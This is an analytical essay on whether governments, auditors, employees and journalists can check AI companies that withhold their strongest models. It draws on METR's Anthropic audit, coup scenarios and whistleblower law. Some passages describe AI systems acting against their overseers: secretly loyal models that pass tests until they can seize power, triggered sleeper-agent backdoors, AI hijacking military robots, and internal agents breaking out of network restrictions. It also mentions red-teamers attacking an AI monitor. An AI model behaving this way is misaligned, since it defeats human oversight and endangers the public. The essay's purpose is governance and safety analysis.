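Project Glasswing prompted a prediction in April that the public would probably never again have access to the most capable model, except briefly. The argument was that anyone with a few dollars had been able to use the best AI since ChatGPT appeared, but Mythos Preview had ended that, and because the other leading companies had similar policies, power would shift irreversibly to those with access. The prediction was compatible with the public eventually getting a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

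For most kinds of work, the public caught up in nine weeks. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was the most capable model Anthropic had trained, and over 95% of Fable sessions had no switch to Opus. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Fable scored 80% and Mythos 80.3%.

The prediction was more accurate for hacking, where Fable performs about as well as the older Opus 4.8. People need Anthropic's approval to use the model's full abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* notes that OpenAI has a similar system for vetted users. But Anthropic loosened even this restriction in October, when it opened a larger programme with three levels of access, to which security professionals can apply.

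The prediction also looks stronger if it includes models that companies haven't released, such as the one OpenAI used on the Millennium Prize problems. But by that standard, the public didn't always have the best model before April either, because companies test and use new models before selling them. Withholding can also be temporary. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it later that year. Eight months is too short to disprove a claim about "never", but so far access has sometimes widened and sometimes narrowed, depending on the subject and the user.

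### Who could make the companies change course

Withholding models increased the American government's involvement. Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview with officials while the public couldn't use it, and by the end of June it had promised them early access to its important new models. This counts against the strong claim that withholding removes external checks, at least at 2026 levels of ability. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants several independent checks, because much of the new access depends on promises between one company and one government.

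The public could influence only what it could see. Researchers were able to end the secrecy around Fable's limits because Anthropic had published the policy, and customers complained about safeguards because they kept encountering them. Neither group had a comparable way to object to how Anthropic used its models internally or to judge the unpublished weaknesses in encryption.

| Case | What people couldn't get | Who pushed back | Result |
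|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from 7 April | The model, unless Anthropic approved them | Sceptics who doubted the danger | Anthropic sold a stronger model with safeguards after nine weeks |
| Fable 5's hidden limits, from 9 June | Full-strength help with building frontier AI, or notice that they weren't getting it | Researchers, including a former employee | Anthropic made the limits visible after a day but kept the restriction |
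| Fable 5's visible safeguards, from 9 June | Its full abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry | Customers | Anthropic loosened the safeguards in September |
| Export controls, 12 to 30 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and Anthropic added a classifier and promised officials earlier access |
| Encryption weaknesses, reported in December | Details of the findings | The NSA, which wanted a pause, and Goldwasser, who opposed slowing research | The companies announced no pause and kept the findings restricted |

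## Can a government still check a company that has far better AI?

In June 2026, an order from the American government made Anthropic take two of its best models offline. The government could enforce the order without having better AI than Anthropic because it had the legal power and the people to do so, and the company's offices, staff and bank accounts were within its reach.

A government can fine a company, jail its managers and search its buildings. It can also target the hardware. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that most of the world's AI computing power sits in a fairly small number of large data centres. A few factories make nearly all the best new chips. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city and is visible in satellite images. Officials can order the grid operator to disconnect a data centre even if they understand nothing about the model it runs.

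A government can even take over the company. In April 1952, President Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The steel companies sued, and about eight weeks after the seizure the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to take the mills without Congress, so he returned them. A company with superhuman AI lawyers might win sooner, but it would still have to go to court to recover its data centres.

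For any of this to work, officials have to find out in time and give the order, and police, soldiers and machines have to carry it out. Officials don't have to outthink the company, but its better AI could interfere with each of these steps.

### When the only defence comes from the company

Cotra expects governments to need AI to deal with others who use it, much as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. If criminals use AI to find flaws in software, defenders need AI to find and fix them first. Auditors may need it to spot subtle fraud that happens thousands of times a minute, and police may need it to stop drones that can hunt down anyone. Eventually every army would depend on AI for protection from other armies' AI.

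A government can check an AI company more easily if several companies sell AI of similar quality. In Cotra's first scenario, one company's AI becomes so much better that neither human institutions nor any other AI can defend against it. The government would then have to rely on that AI (Claude, for example) to protect it from the same AI. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, the AI systems working throughout the government would in effect be double agents.

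In her second scenario, the company keeps its best AI to itself and uses it to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

Both scenarios assume that AI speeds up research so much that a lead of a few months becomes an enormous gap in ability. Cotra thinks there is a good chance of this, but says the details depend heavily on how quickly AI improves once it matches people at AI research. If progress stays near its recent pace, the army can switch to a supplier that is a few months behind, and a secret weapons programme would take long enough for somebody to notice.

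The first scenario also requires the government to have adopted the company's AI, and armies usually buy new equipment slowly. If a company pulled ahead in three months, the army might not have installed much of its software yet. But the army could already depend on the company by then. It might have spent ten years building its systems around an ordinary product that had plenty of competitors, and then accept an update once the company no longer had any competitors. The best time for a government to insist on several suppliers is therefore while there are still competitors to choose from, even if it seems unnecessary then.

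In the second scenario, a company tries to build weapons before the police stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it needs nine months to build something that could hold off an army, and that an employee alerts officials after four. Ordinary police could shut the company down during the next five months because it would not yet have the weapon. The company succeeds only if nobody finds out in time, or if the people who find out decide not to act.

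A company could shorten that race by taking weapons that already exist. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar suggest that AI with strong hacking skills could seize control of an army's robots and autonomous weapons. This would require few people who might reveal the plan, and it becomes easier as the army replaces soldiers, who can't be hacked, with machines.

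Cotra is interested in two remedies. The first would require companies to offer every model they use internally for sale to anyone, so that no company could have the only copy of a superintelligence. If a government then judged a model too dangerous to sell, the company would have to stop using it too. The second would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly retraining them. An outside party would have to verify compliance with either rule.

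### Soldiers and officials who can't refuse

A president who orders the army to arrest the opposition needs soldiers who will do it, but automation could remove that need. In *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay introducing the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, Dean Ball shares Kulveit and colleagues' worry that a state would then no longer have to bargain with its people.

Even dictators have had to compromise because they can't rule alone. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) explains that a dictator's most capable subordinates are also the most dangerous, since a general who wins wars is well placed to lead a coup. Dictators therefore tend to promote loyal mediocrities and govern badly. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could help a dictator watch subordinates more closely or replace them. But a ruler who replaces his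 officials with AI has to trust whoever trains it, and that might be a company.

Forethought describes three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power. One is to openly replace people with AI that obeys a single leader. In one example, tension with a rival country pushes an army to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The robots have to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first when they conflict, so in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders.

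Another danger is secret loyalty, which would come mainly from inside AI companies. A chief executive could replace the engineers with obedient AI, then order it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. That generation would design its successors to be loyal too, and the company would eventually sell some of them to the army. They would pass the army's tests because they would behave normally until they had a chance to seize power. No employee would take part, so nobody could refuse or warn the government.

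Researchers have already shown that part of this is possible. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* takes this as a sign that companies may be able to install secret loyalties. The evidence is limited, because responding to a date is much simpler than recognising a good moment for a coup or passing a loyalty on to another model.

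The third is exclusive access. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of an AI that matched top human experts, each doing a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. If only the chief executive or a few officials could use the best version, they could put more effort into strategy, hacking and weapons than the rest of the world combined.

Plotters might not need to defeat the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening. This limits how much a government gains by buying its robots from several companies. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's robots and one had installed a secret loyalty in its robots, the other two-thirds would protect the government only if somebody ordered them to fight in time. Still, a plotter who controls a third of the robots is in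 a much weaker position than one who controls them all.

All three dangers require AI far beyond what existed when Forethought wrote its report, and the first two also require governments or armies to use it. Forethought thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low if they start early. It wants independent groups to examine models for hidden loyalties, and governments to ensure that no single person can command enough military AI to stage a coup. It also suggests that even powerful leaders have a reason to agree to such rules now, while none of them knows who would end up in control.

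### How likely is a takeover, and by whom?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. A group counts as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. The estimate excludes cases in which power gradually becomes concentrated without anybody deliberately seizing it.

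Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company make up about 8 of the 23 percentage points. Presidents, prime ministers or dictators play a part in most of the other 15. Torges gives the highest probabilities to two possibilities: that an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and that a democracy's leader joins forces with a top AI company. Torges gives company leaders on their own a lower probability mainly because their government can see them becoming too powerful and has the means to stop them.

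The figures rest almost entirely on judgement. For each route, Torges chose a range by combining his gut estimate with the output of a simple model, whose inputs were also gut estimates. He then added up the midpoints of the ranges. His range for the autocracy route is 2% to 10%, so it contributes 6 points to the total. Replacing that 6 with 2 or 10, and leaving the other routes unchanged, would make the total 19% or 27%.

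Nearly all of the routes depend on another guess. Taking over one country doesn't automatically give anyone control of the rest of the world, and Torges puts the chance that a country gains enough of an advantage to dominate all the others at about 70%. If that chance were 35%, and the probability of each route fell in proportion, the total would fall to roughly 12%. By the same rough arithmetic, his 8% for company leaders corresponds to a chance of about 11% that one of them takes over their own country.

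Torges's estimates are one person's guesses, and they cover only the most extreme outcome, so they don't measure the chance that a government fails to check a company. A company could ignore court orders, pay no fines and write its own regulations without taking over the world or even one country. Torges ranks the routes as he does because the leader of a company has to get past a government, while a head of government already runs one, and that reason doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

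### When the president is a partner

The leader of the company with the best AI has no army, and a president may have no superintelligence, so each could supply what the other lacks. If they worked together, the government would stop being an external check on the company, even if every law and agency stayed in place.

From the outside, such an alliance could look like ordinary national security work, with secret contracts, officials in the company's offices and warnings about China. That makes Kokotajlo's forecast that a secretive company would tell the President first worrying, because the President would then know exactly what the company could do and might want to use it.

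Congress, the courts and the states may still check an AI company that is allied with the president. In 1952, steel companies got back the mills Truman had seized because the Supreme Court was independent of him. A government's ability to check an AI company therefore depends on how many parts of the government can learn what the company is doing and act without the others' permission. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. A congressional committee with a few good engineers wouldn't match a superintelligence, but it could call witnesses the President didn't want to testify.

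Some people want the government to limit the companies' power by owning them. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to letting oligarchs control it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* makes a more tentative case, starting from the possibility that the first company to build human-level AI ends up governing the world. Company boards weren't designed to control political power and have never been tested at it. The AI might be loyal to the chief executive, who could also outwit the board or win it over.

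Constitutions have a longer record than company boards of restraining powerful people, but that record comes from governments that needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. A government that owned a superintelligence might need far fewer of them. Nationalisation would also remove the company as a separate centre of power, so the company and the government could no longer resist each other. On Torges's estimates, nationalisation would address the smaller part of the risk and could add to the larger part.

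Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told CBS in September that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could. As quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he said he would prefer some kind of oversight or joint governance by several elected governments, but that it would take years to build. Amodei has an obvious interest in keeping his company, but Forethought's report on coups, written without that interest, similarly advises governments not to merge AI development into one project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

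One reader of Cotra's essay, who writes as Linch, thinks full or partial nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering a state. If a government nationalised the company, the executive branch might control which models are released and even what goals they have. The government could also gain control gradually and informally. A company that gives officials early access to its models, lends them computing power and follows their requests about research still belongs to its shareholders, but it is less able to refuse later requests.

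### Which powers a government can lose for good

A government may wait too long to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He asks what would prevent governments from imposing such a halt later. In the plan he considers, countries would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let one another's inspectors verify compliance.

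He identifies fifteen developments that could make this harder, and judges whether governments could undo each one.

| Could governments undo it? | Development |
|---|---|
| Yes | People find ways to cheat the monitoring of chips |
| Yes | AI companies gain political influence |
| Yes | Countries refuse international inspections |
| Yes | Countries won't punish violations |
| With difficulty | Existing chips spread beyond the reach of inspectors |
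| With difficulty | New chips come from too many factories to track |
| With difficulty | Developers learn to train one model across many small sites |
| With difficulty | Limits on AI research fail |
| With difficulty | Society comes to depend on AI |
| With difficulty | AI development spreads to more countries, or the great powers go to war |
| Almost impossible | Training methods become much more efficient |
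| Almost impossible | New kinds of AI need less computing or become dangerous by running for longer |
| Almost impossible | A developer builds a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Almost impossible | Such a model gets out to the public |
| Almost impossible | AI that can survive without people gets loose |

Barnett lists the political influence of AI companies among the things governments could reverse. This makes sense for lobbying, because voters can elect politicians who don't take a company's money. It makes less sense for a company whose AI collects taxes for the government, but Barnett treats society's dependence on AI separately and expects it to be difficult to undo. If he is right, governments should worry more about contracts they won't be able to leave in ten years than about current lobbying.

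Nobody can reverse gains in training efficiency once researchers everywhere know the methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, then in two years a developer could train an equally good one in the same time with about 11,000 chips at the slow rate, or about 28 at the fast rate. A government could easily find the 100,000-chip project, but the 28-chip project would be much harder to find because it would fit in a small room.

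A finished model is even harder to contain, because a few chips may be enough to run it. The weights of even the largest open models fit on an ordinary hard drive. Normal training also leaves copies on many machines, and Barnett says nobody knows how to prove to another country that a developer has deleted them all. A government could shut down a company's data centres and still not know whether an executive had kept a copy.

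This gives governments a reason to prefer concentration. Five companies that use a few dozen known buildings are much easier to supervise than thousands of owners with small clusters. Barnett calls the concentrated supply of chips "a governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it. Once anyone can download a dangerous model, a government can't withdraw it by giving an order to a company. In this respect, concentrating AI in a few institutions preserves one of the strongest external checks on them rather than removing it.

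Many people can use hardware that is kept in a few places. Barnett suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and letting them rent computing power over the internet instead. A university could then train its own models while inspectors still knew where the chips were. But a government that could cut off a reckless company this way could just as easily abuse that power to cut off the university.

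### What governments are doing now

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had passed. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model. Such a rule would give the government power over products, but it could widen the gap between the AI a company uses internally and the AI available to the public unless it also limited internal use.

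The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with a model a company never sells. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials wouldn't have to rely on what companies chose to tell them. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. But it is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

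Most of its measures would also take 18 months to start. At the recent rate, the best models would gain about 21 points on Epoch AI's index in that time, more than two and a half times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). He worries mainly about AI escaping human control rather than a company seizing power. But if he is even roughly right, the evaluators might arrive after the period when they would have been most useful.

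The government can investigate AI companies without Congress passing a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that later that month the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

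The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. An executive who lies under oath risks prison, however capable the company's AI is. But the commission looks for harm to consumers, and a model that only employees use has no consumers. The FTC could still act if a company misled its customers about safety, but it would find it harder to object to a secret model that the company had never mentioned.

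The pledge that AI companies signed at the White House in September does not make any public authority responsible for receiving reports or imposing sanctions, as Görgen (2026) explains in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*.

China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such standards could cover a model before its release, which American law mostly doesn't do. Chinese companies also have less room to defy their government. Torges expects the leader of an autocracy could fairly easily take direct control of AI developed in their country. The bigger danger in China is therefore that nobody could check the leader.

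### Can other countries do it instead?

If a company captures or joins its own government, foreign governments may be the only ones left that can resist it. They can refuse to buy its products, withhold parts for its chips, or build their own AI. But each also has a reason to race, because a country that slows its own companies may fall behind those that don't.

One answer is an international agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario by Kokotajlo's team in which the United States realises that it can't control AI development while racing China, and the two countries then regulate AI jointly. Barnett thinks world leaders would be unlikely to accept the necessary inspections today, but he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors monitor their nuclear sites under the START treaties even though they hardly trusted each other.

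Another answer is to threaten sabotage, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, if one country seems close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and with strikes on data centres if those fail. The idea is that no country will make the attempt because each expects this response.

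Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that countries can't reliably see how close their rivals are to superintelligence. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but a breakthrough in training methods may leave no sign outside the lab. A country that wrongly believed its rival was about to succeed could start an unnecessary war, and one that noticed too late would be unable to stop its rival. A company that hides its best model makes both mistakes more likely, since foreign intelligence agencies have to guess what the model can do.

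Sabotage is also a poor way to restrain a company. To stop Anthropic or OpenAI by force, a foreign government would have to attack the United States, and most American politicians would probably respond by protecting the company.

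## Can auditors, employees and the press see enough to act?

Congress, a court or a foreign government can respond to what an AI company does only if somebody tells it. When the company keeps its best model internal, that information has to come from the few outsiders it gives access to, its employees, or the press.

Whether so few people can replace the scrutiny of a public release depends on four tests, which work much as they would for restaurant inspectors:

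- They can examine the real systems. Photographs of the kitchen aren't enough.
- The company neither pays them nor picks them. If the restaurant does, they have a reason to overlook the mouse.
- They can publish what they find, along with the evidence.
- Someone with power over the company can act on the findings. Inspectors who can't close the kitchen need an official who can.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

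METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether some obstacle would soon end it. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

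Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at the equivalent of only two and a half full-time people, but the team saw a lot. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building its own successors) quotes METR's list, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and training efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic held back a few items that it considered too sensitive.

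According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and on what staff said. Such evidence is reasonable for measuring the speed of research, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a model had a secret loyalty. Companies have sometimes allowed more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models.

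METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a result that someone can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. On the main measurement, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period.

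The estimate is rough. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and Brinsa reports that different assumptions about the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate may also be too high, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate how much the models have improved, and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

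In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much larger number, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since a researcher who can set up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait a week for the chips to run them.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

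People who followed only Anthropic's products could have missed the change in the pace of progress. Zvi accepts that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos Preview being a single jump and progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. The unreleased models don't fit that account, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. A few people with internal records learned more about the pace of progress than the public could have from another product launch.

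### What Anthropic cut

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could tell readers where the cuts mattered but couldn't show what was missing. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give rivals a roadmap. Both reasons are plausible, but they also suit the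 company. Readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to publish and how much was only commercially valuable.

METR seems to have lost some of its freedom to publish as it gained access. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it cut nothing. An evaluator who sees only what a company is comfortable sharing will rarely write anything the company needs to remove. In November, when METR had seen far more, Anthropic also cut far more.

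METR is more independent. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies let it use their models for free. METR's *Updates* page lists commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so METR doesn't need the companies' money.

An outside evaluator does need the company's permission, though. Anthropic invited METR and could choose a gentler evaluator next time. There is no sign of that yet. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR access three months later.

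### A threshold in a share prospectus

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version. Brinsa writes that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

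The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", could be literally true of 1.97 and still mislead, because a reader might easily imagine 1.3. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, which nobody could have established without seeing both versions.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

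Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic progress caused by AI, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. Cotra, who works at METR, read the policy alongside the November assessment and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not have to concede that its current models had already crossed the threshold.

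METR's report may have hastened the statement, but McCandlish had already promised an update on the company's compliance with its policy. No outsider can enforce the policy, but investors can sue over a false statement in the filing, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, can investigate it. Selling shares therefore gave some outsiders legal power over Anthropic that they hadn't had before.

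### Staff the company can't replace

A company can choose not to let auditors in, but it needs researchers, whether human or AI, to do its research. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The employees knew about the project and could judge it, and Google needed them.

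A large staff also makes secrets hard to keep. As an invented example, suppose a project needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling outsiders about it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. With 30 people, it is 74%. A company would probably also choose those 30 for their loyalty, which would make silence even more likely.

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo expects a secret AI project to need fewer people than Maven or Dragonfly, the censored search engine that Google planned for China. For now, people are still needed. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and rarely makes fully independent contributions. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that about 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for a person. That delay also gives a company in a race a reason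 to stop relying on people.

The employees who remain may not know much about what the AI is doing. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the 50 or so flagged records Anthropic's staff read each week are at most about one in a million of all the company's records of AI activity.

Whistleblowers can't report a problem that nobody inside has understood, even if there are visible signs of it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes how AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July.

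### Leaving, and being made to leave

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, stayed, but he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

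Days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic. Altman made the same promise about access. The resignation probably added to the pressure, although people were also worried about other incidents. The resignation didn't visibly slow the company, since METR's estimate of a doubled pace is for October.

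By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that he called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

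Bengio's advice would put real pressure on the companies if enough people took it while their labour was still scarce. But the people most worried about safety are also the most likely to notice something wrong and report it, so if they all left, the companies would have fewer potential witnesses.

The day after Bengio's appeal, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety.

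Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. Perhaps the researchers were careless with secrets that OpenAI was entitled to protect. But other employees don't know exactly what they can share either, and may now tell evaluators less than the rules permit. OpenAI did give METR some access. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI. They found several new weaknesses.

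California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with authority to deal with it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across something alarming may not qualify. The listed recipients don't include newspapers or evaluators such as METR.

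The danger must also fit SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. An employee who revealed that executives were using a secret model to crush their competitors might get no protection from the law, although other employment laws could help. Someone who knew that a company had lied to investors would have a better option in the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. Federal law also forbids retaliation against them.

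### What reporters can find

Newspapers don't work for AI companies and can publish almost anything they can verify, but they rarely have access to internal models. According to KSL's report, most details about the technology and its risks have come from the companies themselves. Exceptions usually start with a mistake or a source, as when a data leak let Fortune reveal Mythos Preview.

Reporters can find out more about activities that leave traces outside the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Suppliers, lenders and landlords know something about deals of that size, but they can't tell reporters what the company's best model does with the chips.

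The press also makes other checks work better. Few people would read METR's assessment, but the Associated Press brought its main finding to investors days before Anthropic hoped to sell them shares.

### Making disclosure routine

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest what companies should report without waiting for an invited auditor. Existing laws ask for some reporting on internal use, but don't specify the details. Their proposal has four parts:

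| Subject | Examples of what a company would report | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Scores on tests of AI research skills, differences from public models, and the share of computing that internal models use | How fast the internal-public gap is growing |
| Use | The jobs AI does, how long it works without human direction, and the share of changes to training that an expert reviews | How much of the research people still control |
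| Safeguards | How the company monitors its AI, and whether its staff have tried to fool the monitors | Whether anyone has tested the protections |
| Rules and access | Forbidden uses, plans for bad behaviour, and roughly how many people have access and how senior they are | How few people could misuse the model, or report its misuse |

Companies would publish test scores after each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner. They would publish summaries of the sensitive parts and give the details to regulators or auditors in confidence.

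The proposal covers any model that does important work on the company's own AI, even if customers can also buy it. This is sensible because a model sold as an ordinary product can also have access to the company's training systems. But the definition leaves out a model that only helps executives with lobbying or takeovers. That is a serious gap for someone worried about the company's power over everyone else, and an extra question about commercial and political uses would fill it.

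Pistillo and colleagues focus on who makes the decisions. Companies are handing three parts of research over to AI: doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do next. The first handover is well advanced. Claude writes over 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. People still make the largest decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model, but the companies expect AI to run the whole process in 2027 or 2028.

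They warn that the people nominally in charge may by then be approving work they don't understand, while outside officials have no consistent figures showing how close that point is. They want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set a minimum standard quickly, so every company reports the same measures. An official could then see, for example, that the share of decisions made by AI had doubled since spring.

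Both proposals rely on companies to describe themselves accurately, and Anthropic's August report shows how a technically accurate description can mislead. Kokotajlo's plan depends less on trust. Once a company's AI reached an agreed score, the company would have to post its best internal results on a public leaderboard. At least ten thousand outside researchers would then have heavily monitored access to every model still in internal use, so they could look for faults and study how to make the models safe.

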